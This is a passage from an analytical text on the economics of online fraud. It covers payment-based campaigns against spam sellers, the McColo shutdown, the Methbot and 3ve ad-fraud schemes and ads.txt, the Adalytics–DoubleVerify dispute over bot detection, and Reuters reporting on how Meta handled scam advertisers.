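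The software sellers faced a more determined opponent, a large manufacturer that went after all of them and complained about each new account they opened. Any bank that accepted them could therefore expect trouble. In November 2011 the operators of one program, OEMPay, told their spammers that its bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A week or so later, a member of an underground forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programs had closed. That was an exaggeration, but McCoy and colleagues found that the campaign had devastated the trade. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies had more money and experience.

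Some of the surviving sellers adapted by trying to screen out test buyers. Over two years, 14 pharmacy programs telephoned the researchers to confirm orders, and a few demanded a scan of an identity document or bank card. These sellers now had their own detection problem. They had to find a few investigators among many real customers, and they lost sales when they mistook a customer for an investigator. After one program began asking for photo identification, a spammer who advertised for the program reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

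Other sellers took advantage of the fact that only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Two programs that sold counterfeit software dropped the complaining manufacturer's products but kept selling other companies' software through the same banks. Pharmacies began replacing Viagra and other branded drugs with generic versions.

Sellers also lied to the banks about their business. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business. Nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments had the correct code in 2010, but by mid-2012 close to 70% had a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. A bank that discovered such an arrangement could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

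A test purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars, while a lost account could cost the seller more than $1 million in withheld revenue. Brand owners had a commercial reason to pay for the work because the counterfeits competed with their products. The merchant banks had earned high fees from these sellers and had less reason to act until the card networks threatened them with fines. Honest businesses in the high-risk category probably also faced more checks and higher fees, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure this.

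### The McColo shutdown

An earlier attempt to cut off a service that spammers needed reduced spam quickly but only temporarily. McColo, a web-hosting company in California, housed the control servers of several large botnets. On 11 November 2008 its two internet providers disconnected it, after a *Washington Post* investigation showed them what McColo's customers were doing. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008), the botnets controlled from McColo's servers had been sending more than 75% of the world's spam.

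After McColo was shut down, Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other organisations reported falls of 5% to 90%, partly because some of them counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Mail that blocklists rejected fell proportionately more than spam as a whole, so the shutdown removed a lot of spam that many recipients would never have seen.

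The computers were still infected and could still receive instructions. When McColo briefly got back online through another provider, its bots started sending spam again. Two weeks after the shutdown, one security company estimated that spam had returned to about two-thirds of its old level, and another put it at less than half. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reported that, by Google's figures, spam had fully recovered by the second half of March 2009. Google's researchers thought that spammers were now building sturdier botnets and running some of them below capacity to avoid attention.

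The campaign against counterfeit software probably did more lasting damage than the McColo shutdown because brand owners could easily repeat what they had done. One more test purchase revealed a seller's new account, whereas finding and disconnecting the botnets' new control servers would have required another investigation and the cooperation of more internet providers. The pharmacies' survival fits this explanation, since brand owners pursued them less persistently. Concentration alone does not explain the difference, because McColo was at least as concentrated a target as the three banks. Replacement time does not explain it either, since spam took four months to recover, while a seller could find a new bank in weeks. The outcomes measured in the two cases differ, however, because McCoy and colleagues tracked payments and did not report whether the total amount of spam fell.

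### The cost to everyone else

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including spending on defences. It put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million a year. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost other people about $100. The true ratio is probably higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue.

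This imbalance means even an expensive measure against spam could be worthwhile for society. But most of the cost of spam fell on email users and mail providers, who could not close merchant accounts, while the merchant banks that could close them bore very little of it.

### Cryptocurrency, theft and extortion

Spammers depended on banks because their customers wanted to pay by card. Some sellers who could no longer accept cards tried bank transfers, Western Union or cash on delivery. By 2012 counterfeit software sellers had also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Someone looking for cheap software had little reason to learn to use Bitcoin if another shop accepted Visa.

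Pressure on payments also worked against another trade with willing customers. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that charge a fee to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Action against the services' payment system limited what they could do and made accepting payments riskier.

Ransomware extorts money by locking a victim's files, and the criminal, not the victim, chooses the method of payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that ransomware victims had paid about $814 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. The 2024 figure is still about four times Rao and Reiley's estimate for the whole spam business, and no merchant bank could have refused the payments because they were made in cryptocurrency.

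Theft doesn't depend on willing buyers either. In the Storm experiment, a malware message was more than 50 times as likely to succeed as a pharmacy message. Thieves who empty bank accounts still need the money mules that Herley described, because banks can reverse the transfers, but cryptocurrency thieves don't need them, because nobody can reverse a typical payment once the network has confirmed it.

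Most of these criminals eventually want ordinary money, so the exchanges and launderers that convert their coins are the nearest equivalent to the spammers' banks. Companies that issue dollar-backed coins can also freeze them. But launderers have proved easier to replace than merchant banks. In May 2025 the messaging service Telegram shut down Huione Guarantee, a very large market where online scammers hired people to launder their proceeds. Much of its business soon moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival also on Telegram.

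## Bots that view and click advertisements

Unlike pharmacy spammers, who earned nothing until somebody bought pills, website owners can earn money without selling anything to visitors. Advertisers pay them each time an ad appears on a page or a visitor clicks on it. A fraudster can therefore set up a website, or something that passes for one, and use software to supply the visitors. The advertising industry calls views and clicks "invalid traffic" when they do not come from real, interested people. These fraudsters sell ad space, whereas fraudulent advertisers buy it to deceive the people who see their ads.

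### How an automated ad sale works

*The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and the bot-detection company White Ops (now HUMAN Security), describes how web ads are usually sold. When someone opens a web page, the site's owner, or publisher, offers the empty ad space through a supply-side platform. The platform sends bid requests, which normally describe the page and the visitor's device. Advertisers bid through demand-side platforms, which estimate what the view is worth to them, and the winner's ad loads. This process happens billions of times a day, in the milliseconds before a page appears, and a space may pass through several auctions before it is filled.

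The table shows how the companies involved might divide $10 that an advertiser pays for 1,000 views. The amounts are invented.

| Company | Work | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans the campaign | $0.50 |
| Demand-side platform | Bids for the advertiser | $1.50 |
| Verification vendor | Judges whether the visitors are human | $0.10 |
| Supply-side platform | Sells the space | $1.40 |
| Publisher | Provides the page and the visitors | $6.50 |

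If all 1,000 visitors were bots, each company would still receive the same amount and only the advertiser would lose money, unless someone noticed and arranged a refund. Fraudsters also try to take small sums from many companies so that the losses look unconnected.

In the profit condition, the response rate r is close to 1, because the fraudster is paid for each fake view that passes the checks and doesn't need to persuade anyone. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $4 per million messages, whereas a million fake views would earn $1,000 even at a dollar per thousand. The fraudster's main difficulties are getting past the checks and paying for machines that look like ordinary people's computers.

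### Methbot

Aleksandr Zhukov faked both the visitors and the websites. His company, Media Methane, posed as an advertising network, and other networks paid it to place ads on publishers' sites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 data-centre servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, according to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (2021), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Media Methane told buyers that these pages belonged to more than 6,000 real publishers, including *The New York Times*, a practice known as domain spoofing.

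The servers imitated people by simulating mouse movements, stopping videos midway and appearing to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, and registered them in the names of large American internet providers, so the servers looked like home computers.

White Ops exposed the operation in December 2016, named it Methbot, and estimated that it could earn between $2.6 million and $5.2 million a day. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that White Ops had multiplied the number of video ads the servers could load, roughly 300 million a day, by an average price of $13 per thousand. The scheme ran for more than two years, but prosecutors put the victims' total payments at just over $7 million, which is less than three days' earnings at White Ops's estimated rate.

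White Ops estimated what the servers could have earned if they had sold every view at the average price, whereas prosecutors counted payments they could prove, so the true total may be higher than the prosecutors' $7 million. But Zhukov's 75% share of the proceeds came to more than $4.8 million, which also suggests a total in the millions. Prosecutors attributed billions of fake views to the scheme, so $7 million works out to at most about $3.50 per thousand views.

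White Ops published Methbot's IP addresses so that ad companies could block them, and the scheme ended that month. To continue, Zhukov would have had to lease and falsely register hundreds of thousands of new addresses. Bulgarian police arrested him in 2018, and an American judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2021.

### 3ve

Google and White Ops found 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot. At first it looked like an ordinary small botnet, but in 2017 it grew to 3–12 billion bid requests a day. It had three branches. The first ran bots in data centres but sent their traffic through infected home computers and hijacked corporate IP addresses. The second opened hidden browsers on the infected computers themselves. These two mostly sold views of counterfeit websites. The third ran openly from data centres and seems to have sold fake visitors to the owners of other sites.

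*Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2018) describes the charges over Methbot and the hidden-browser branch of 3ve. The table uses figures from the later trial for Methbot and the indictment's allegations for 3ve.

| | Methbot | 3ve, hidden-browser branch |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
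| Machines | Over 2,000 rented servers | Over 1.7 million infected computers |
| Source of home-like addresses | Over 765,000 leased addresses with false registrations | The infected computers' own connections |
| Paid by victims | Over $7 million | Over $29 million |

The 3ve branch took in about $17 per infected computer over almost three years. The computers' owners unknowingly supplied electricity and internet connections, as they had for the spammers' botnets.

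Blocking addresses would only have interrupted 3ve, because its operators could quickly get new ones. They checked whether security companies had flagged a computer as fraudulent, and they changed their code after each surge in activity. They also had more than 60,000 accounts for selling ad space, so losing one would have made almost no difference, whereas a counterfeit-software seller who lost one merchant account might have to close for weeks.

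Google and White Ops therefore hid their work from the operators. They assembled nearly 20 partners and referred the case to law enforcement. After Malaysian police arrested one of the suspected operators, Sergey Ovsyannikov, in October 2018, the FBI took control of 31 internet domains and searched 89 servers. American authorities also obtained warrants to seize bank accounts in Switzerland and elsewhere. *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the "3ve" ad fraud operation* (Bjorke, 2018) reported that 3ve's bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

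The McColo shutdown cut spam almost as suddenly, but the spammers remained free and rebuilt their botnets. Google and White Ops thought that losing money had never stopped ad fraudsters from starting again, so the arrests may have mattered more than the seized servers. Two of the people charged had pleaded guilty by the time Zhukov was sentenced, according to CyberScoop's *Aleksandr Zhukov, self-described 'king of fraud,' is sentenced to 10 years*. Bjorke's figures cover only 3ve, so they do not show whether ad fraud declined overall.

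### Lists of authorised sellers

Methbot and 3ve could sell counterfeit space because buyers had no easy way to check whether a seller represented the publisher named in a bid request. In May 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, introduced ads.txt to give them one. A publisher posts a text file on its own website. Each line names an ad platform and an account that may sell the publisher's space there, and states whether the account belongs to the publisher or to a reseller. Before bidding, a demand-side platform can compare the seller's account with the list. A fraudster who cannot edit the publisher's website cannot add an account to the list. SPF, an email check, works in much the same way.

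Publishers adopted the ads.txt standard quickly. Bjorke counted more than 620,000 domains with an ads.txt file by November 2018. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) tracked the files for 15 months. Among the 100,000 most popular websites, more than 60% of those that sold ads through real-time auctions had adopted the standard. Exchanges and advertisers generally seemed to respect the lists, but some major exchanges still bought unauthorised views, and many files contained errors.

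Buyers can use the list to check the seller but not the visitor. A fraudster can create a website, publish a valid ads.txt file for it and send bots to the site. An honest publisher may buy extra visitors from a supplier without knowing that they are bots. The third branch of 3ve seems to have sold this kind of traffic, which ads.txt would not have stopped. In the profit condition, ads.txt mainly lowers the margin m, because views on an unknown site sell for less than views on a famous newspaper's site.

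Fraudsters also found weaknesses in the lists. In 2020 the verification vendor Integral Ad Science described a scheme it called 404bot, which sold views of non-existent pages on real publishers' domains. It exploited publishers' long, unchecked lists of authorised sellers. *The Inventory Is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) found misinformation sites that shared seller accounts with unrelated websites, which led reputable brands to buy space on them unknowingly.

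Other fraudsters turned to phone apps and internet-connected televisions. In 2021 HUMAN Security described a botnet, Pareto, in which nearly a million infected Android devices posed as televisions and streaming boxes. By then the IAB Tech Lab had extended its ads.txt lists to apps. Nobody measured total fraud before and after ads.txt, so it is unclear how much moved and how much stopped.

### Whether an ad network gains by fighting click fraud

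An ad network takes a share of what advertisers pay for fraudulent clicks. Two theoretical papers examined whether it is better off ignoring the fraud.

Wilbur and Zhu (2009), in *Click Fraud*, modeled a search engine that auctions the ads beside its results. In their simplest case, advertisers know exactly what share of clicks is fraudulent and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Advertisers then reduce their bids by that share. Suppose a keyword brings 1,000 real clicks at $1 each, and fraudsters add 250 fake ones. A fifth of all clicks are now fake, so the price falls to 80 cents:

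1,250 × $0.80 = $1,000

When the search engine removes the fraud, it earns exactly what it did before, and the advertisers pay the same for their real customers.

When advertisers are unsure how much click fraud there is, its effect on the search engine's revenue depends on how closely they compete for the keyword. If several compete closely, they cut their budgets to limit the possible loss, and the search engine's revenue can fall. If one advertiser values the keyword much more than its rivals do, fraud may instead transfer part of that advertiser's profit to the search engine. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suggested that a neutral third party audit search engines' fraud detection.

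Mungamuru, Weis and Garcia-Molina (2008) answered more definitely in *Should Ad Networks Bother Fighting Click Fraud? (Yes, They Should.)*. In their model, several ad networks compete for publishers as well as advertisers. Each network decides how strictly to filter clicks, and advertisers pay according to what a network's clicks are worth to them. A network that fights fraud aggressively gains an advantage over its competitors.

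Publishers can give an ad network a reason to reduce fraud. Suppose the clicks in the example above come from ads on other people's websites. The network's revenue is still $1,000, but $200 of it now comes from clicks on the fraudsters' sites, and the price of honest publishers' clicks falls from $1 to 80 cents. Honest publishers then have a reason to move to a network with less fraud, where advertisers will pay more per click. This pressure disappears if publishers have no other network to join or advertisers cannot tell which network has less fraud.

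The two papers thus agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Mungamuru and colleagues assume that networks compete and that advertisers can judge the quality of the clicks they buy. Wilbur and Zhu model a single search engine on which advertisers compete with each other. They also consider the case where advertisers do not know how much fraud there is.

Some publishers do see fraud as a threat to their reputation. The Arena Group, which manages several magazine websites, told the advertising-research company Adalytics that bots and data centres generated about 25% to 30% of its traffic, and sometimes more than 40%. It said that showing ads to this traffic would bring in extra money in the short term but drive advertisers away once they lost trust. Advertisers would lose trust for this reason only if they found out that their ads were being shown to bots.

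### Ads shown to bots that identified themselves

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published by Adalytics in March 2025, argued that advertisers often did not find out when their ads were shown to bots. To avoid guessing which visitors were bots, it used records from three crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, all with harmless purposes. Together the records covered more than two million websites and over seven years.

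HTTP Archive, which studies how websites work, runs its crawler from Google's data centres and openly identifies it as a bot. The industry's shared list of known bots has included it since 2013. The second crawler, URLScan.io, checks links for security threats and usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. The third, run by an unnamed company, also looks like an ordinary browser.

Adalytics found that these crawlers had received ads from thousands of brands and from the US Navy and other government bodies. Blocking a bot that identifies itself isn't difficult. When Adalytics set a browser to identify itself as HTTP Archive's crawler, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* blocked it, but *The Washington Post* and *USA Today* still showed it ads.

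Adalytics also checked how one of Integral Ad Science's tools for publishers had labelled these visits. The tool recognised 83% of visits from declared bots and 23% of visits from undeclared bots, and marked the rest as human. The sample contained no people, so Adalytics could not measure how often the tool mistook a person for a bot. In an earlier test, the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought bot visits for a purpose-built website, and Integral Ad Science's filter recognised only 17% of them.

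Showing an ad to a bot costs the advertiser money only if someone charges for the view. Adalytics wrote that its clients' records and invoices suggested the clients had paid for some of these views. It did not publish the invoices, and it made no claim about how many ads bots received overall or which company was at fault.

### The dispute over who paid

DoubleVerify (2025), one of the largest verification vendors, replied that the premise was wrong. Vendors can check a view before the advertiser bids or after the ad appears. DoubleVerify stated that if its first check misses an ordinary bot, the second removes the view from the billable total. It estimated that less than 0.3% of views came from ordinary bots that, for technical reasons, it could not filter before the bid. At average prices, those views would account for less than $30,000 of a $10 million annual budget, and the advertiser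 would lose that money only if the second check or the billing also failed.

DoubleVerify reviewed the 115 examples in Adalytics's report. It found no sign of its own measurement in 62 and no longer had the data for another 10. It said it had correctly identified the bots in the remaining 43 after the ads appeared. It also objected that Adalytics had called its work the largest analysis of declared bot traffic, although more than 90% of the examples came from URLScan.io. URLScan.io's chief executive had told DoubleVerify that the scanner does not identify itself as a bot, because doing so would defeat its purpose.

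This objection weakens many of Adalytics's examples, but it does not explain why HTTP Archive's crawler received ads. And DoubleVerify checked its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

The Media Rating Council, which sets standards for measuring ads and accredits companies that meet them, supported part of DoubleVerify's account in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). It requires accredited vendors to filter out known bots after ads appear, and it audits whether they do. It does not require them to block bots before the bid, and it warns that doing so can reveal the vendors' methods. A fraudster whose bots stop receiving ads can keep changing the bots until the ads return, much as a spammer can test messages against a filter. The fraudster learns less if the vendor shows the ad and discounts the view later.

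That reasoning applies best to bots that try to avoid detection. The council acknowledged that ad platforms could themselves check the public lists of known bots at little risk. Vendors such as DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security only supply information, and the platforms decide whether to use it and whether to serve the ad. The council had not audited the Integral Ad Science tool that produced the 17% and 77% figures.

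The council also said it has no insight into billing, so its audits can support DoubleVerify's claim that it removes bots from its counts but cannot show what advertisers paid. A corrected count saves an advertiser money only if the platform bills from it or refunds the difference. DoubleVerify tells its customers about views from malicious traffic so that they can seek reimbursement from the publishers. Adalytics pointed out that some advertisers do not receive records detailed enough to check their invoices. Like the advertisers Wilbur and Zhu described, they know that fraud exists but not how much of it they are paying for.

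Both companies had a financial interest in the argument. Adalytics sells a service that examines ad purchases, and its website said it published research partly to attract clients. DoubleVerify charges by the number of ads it measures. Integral Ad Science also earns money from the publishers whose traffic it judges, including $15.7 million in the first quarter of 2024. According to a description Adalytics cited, advertisers pay the fee for Integral Ad Science's pre-bid service only on bids they win. The company would therefore earn no fee when it persuaded an advertiser not to buy a fake view, although the advertiser might spend the money on another view and pay the fee then.

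DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. Adalytics called the suit an attempt by a large corporation to shut down protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. On 27 April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland, Theodore Chuang, let most of the claims proceed. As MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* explained, Chuang had to assume at this stage that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide who was right.

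Chuang also doubted parts of the case. DoubleVerify had argued that some of the ads might belong to customers who had not switched on its pre-bid filter. But the legal summary *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims* (2026) notes that the company had not alleged that many of its customers advertise without the filter. Matching a sample of bot views to advertisers' final invoices would test the central claim more directly.

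Both companies kept expanding during the dispute. In September 2026 BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 ad platforms, began offering its suppliers free Adalytics audits (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). BidSwitch also earns money from routing the ad space being audited. The media-measurement company Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion, and the sale was still pending in early November. Nielsen is privately owned and publishes no quarterly accounts, so PPC Land expected outsiders to learn less about DoubleVerify's business after the sale.

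### Estimates of the losses

The most widely quoted estimates of ad fraud are large but often disagree. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group, predicted that losses would probably exceed $50 billion a year by 2025. In 2022 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade group, cited a 2019 estimate by Juniper Research of $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year. The association's own study with White Ops had put losses to bots in 2019 at $5.8 billion. In 2025 the campaign group Check My Ads publicised Adalytics's findings using a figure of $84 billion a year, which DoubleVerify traced to Juniper.

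Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. DoubleVerify objected that Juniper's figures covered deliberate fraud, not harmless crawlers like those Adalytics studied. Some estimates also include ads that never appeared, or that people saw on worse sites than the advertiser had paid for. In the Methbot case, an estimate based on the number of fake views and an average price differed greatly from the payments investigators later traced.

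Figures from court cases are firmer but cover only the fraud that prosecutors can prove. Victims of Methbot and the indicted branch of 3ve paid about $36 million combined. DoubleVerify's revenue was $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). Besides detecting fraud, its customers pay it to check whether people could see their ads and what content appeared beside them.

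## Scam advertisers on Meta and the price of enforcement

When the advertiser is the fraudster, the people who see the ad bear the loss, but the platform that shows it still earns money. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the best-documented case, because Reuters obtained internal documents covering about four years. The Reuters articles, from November and December 2025, appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the documents give a selective and distorted picture of how the company fights fraud.

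### What scam advertisers paid

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that Meta later found it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Counting only scam ads with clear signs of fraud, such as a false claim to represent a celebrity or a well-known brand, Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

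If both numbers are roughly right, these advertisers paid about $1,280 per million views. Hiring someone to send a million spam messages used to cost a little under $80. The cost of each attempt, c in the profit condition, is therefore much higher for a scam advertiser than it was for a spammer, and Meta receives the money. Meta can raise c at any time, but it loses income if the scammer leaves.

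### The 95% threshold

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. In the statements Reuters published, Stone did not directly address this threshold, but said that Meta fights scams aggressively because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them.

A simple model shows what such a threshold implies. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, H the platform's cost of leaving a fraudster in place, and B its cost of banning an honest advertiser. Banning is the cheaper choice when

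p·H > (1 − p)·B

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so B/H = p/(1 − p). At 95%, B/H is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A platform that set its threshold this way would be treating one mistaken ban as 19 times as costly to itself as one fraudster left alone. This ratio is inferred from the threshold and is not a documented motive. Reuters did not report how Meta arrived at 95%.

A high threshold does not by itself show greed. Sahami and colleagues' spam filter blocked a message only when its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9%, which by the same formula makes losing a real message 999 times as bad as reading a junk one. But that filter's user suffered from both kinds of error, whereas most of the harm from a scam ad falls on its victims. H includes only the harm that comes back to the platform through fines, lawsuits and departing users or advertisers, and the fraudster's spending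 on ads reduces H further.

Suppose B is $19,000 and H is $1,000, which puts the threshold at 95%. If the platform also had to pay $18,000 towards the losses each fraudster causes, H would equal B and the threshold would fall to 50%. If Meta's estimates are accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a 90% score are fraudsters, and the 95% threshold spares all 1,000, while the 50% threshold would spare none.

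Meta was even more lenient with some customers. According to a 2024 document, it blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some of its biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and stay on the platform. Mistakenly banning a big spender costs the platform more, which would raise B, but a large fraudster also reaches more victims. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

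### Limits on lost revenue

According to other documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. That amount included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

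The allowance was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the higher-risk scam ads. The limit was probably looser than this percentage makes it look, because another advertiser can take the space when Meta blocks an ad, so Meta may lose only the difference in price. The limit also applied to only one team. Overall, Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

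Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In a November 2024 document, staff noted that income from the higher-risk ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. They also wrote that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

### Charging suspects more

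Meta charges advertisers more if it suspects them of fraud but is not sure enough to ban them. It sells ad space by auction, and in 2024 it began requiring these advertisers to bid higher than others to win, which it called "penalty bids". Stone said the purpose was to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive.

Suppose two honest advertisers bid $10 and $8 for 1,000 views, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid. With the penalty, the platform counts only half of a suspect's bid, so a suspect must bid $20 to match the $10 bid. The table shows the platform's income.

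| Suspect's highest bid | No penalty | Penalty | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $10, from the suspect | $8, from an honest advertiser | $8, from an honest advertiser |
| $30 | $10, from the suspect | $20, from the suspect | $8, from an honest advertiser |

The penalty works like a tax. It drives out the suspect who can afford only $15, as a ban would, but the suspect who can afford $30 stays and pays double. The penalty raises c in the profit condition, which stops scams that earn less per view than the new price. The most lucrative scams survive, including some that are lucrative because they take so much from each victim.

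Whether the platform benefits from penalty pricing depends on what it would do otherwise. Compared with charging everyone the same, the platform in this example gains $10 from each suspect who stays and loses $2 for each who drops out, so its income falls if more than five drop out for every one who stays. Stone said that tests in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the policy deterred some scammers and Meta did not profit from adopting it. Compared with a ban, however, the platform earns $12 more from each suspect who stays. Penalty pricing can therefore deter fraud and still give the platform a reason not to ban suspects, because the extra income lowers H and so raises the ban threshold.

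Stone gave no figures for either decline, and user reports are a poor measure of fraud. Meta's own staff estimated that in 2023 the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages, so some users may have stopped reporting. A count of how many people lost money before and after the change would be more convincing.

Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers in 2024, when Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more and kept doing business with it, but later cut ties. Reuters tried to visit the company's listed headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

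Penalty pricing is gentler than a ban on honest advertisers who are wrongly suspected, because they can keep advertising at a higher price. Liu's adjustable puzzle for email had the same advantage. But nobody profited from the computing time the puzzle used, whereas Meta both decides who looks suspicious and collects the penalty. Paying the penalty into a fund for victims would keep the deterrent and remove most of the conflict of interest.

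### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which also supply smaller agencies. Meta's revenue from China exceeded $18 billion in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of it came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content.

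A special team using stepped-up enforcement tools cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. At 2024 revenue, a reduction of that size is worth about $1.8 billion a year. Meta then told the team to pause. A late-2024 document attributes the pause to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned ads had climbed back to about 16% of revenue from China. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

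The fall is good evidence that Meta could have removed many more of these ads. If 19% had been the lowest Meta could reach with its detectors, the team could not have halved it in six months.

The rise is harder to interpret because Meta changed several things at about the same time. Stone said Meta had reimposed the freeze on new agencies by late 2024, so new arrivals are less likely to explain the whole increase, although agencies already admitted could keep operating. Fraudsters might have found ways around the team even if it had stayed. There is also no comparison group, such as similar advertisers in a country where enforcement did not change, and Stone said scams were increasing across the internet. The percentages come from Meta's classification and include gambling and pornography as well as scams, so they do not measure what victims lost.

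Meta's arrangements with the agencies probably contributed to the problem. When its systems flagged an ad from a favoured agency, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, and that review could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, with more than three-quarters of the spending coming from protected accounts. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts that ran $2.8 million of the harmful ads each month, and expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

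### New accounts and identity checks

A banned advertiser could return under a new identity, which is called whitewashing, because opening a Facebook account took little more than a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number. Horwitz told three resellers of the agencies' protected accounts that his ads would break Meta's rules, and each set up an account for $30 or less plus a commission. The ads asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week and reached more than 20,000 users.

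Checking every advertiser's identity would make new accounts more expensive. One supplier quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Meta estimated that introducing checks worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It decided to adopt them only where the law required it. By then, Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet", that the supplier's process was too slow, and that advertisers Meta considers verified now provide 70% of its revenue.

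In 2024, Taiwan required large platforms to verify all advertisers. Its regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. The regulators had raised H in the ban condition. They needed to collect only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation scams by 94% over a year, but it had also introduced software to scan ads and a website where citizens could report them. Neither figure measures how much fraud stopped altogether, because when Meta could no longer show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its systems showed them more often in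 other countries. Meta staff wrote that the harm moved with the ads.

### Lawsuits and regulators

The Reuters articles have since become evidence in court. The US Virgin Islands cited them repeatedly when it sued Meta in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). California's Santa Clara County sued in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads.

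Peter Neronha, Rhode Island's attorney general, accuses Meta of breaking the state's law against deceptive trade practices. His office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* mainly alleges that Meta told the public it worked hard to prevent scam ads while profiting from them, and that its design and targeting tools helped scammers find likely victims. The state also objects to Meta charging some suspected scammers more instead of blocking them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). One example is an ad that claimed to reverse Alzheimer's disease within 45 days. Meta's public ad library held over 2,000 versions of it. Rhode Island wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

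*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Stone called the suit "unfounded" and said Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state's complaint is only partly independent evidence of what Meta did, because it draws on the Reuters documents.

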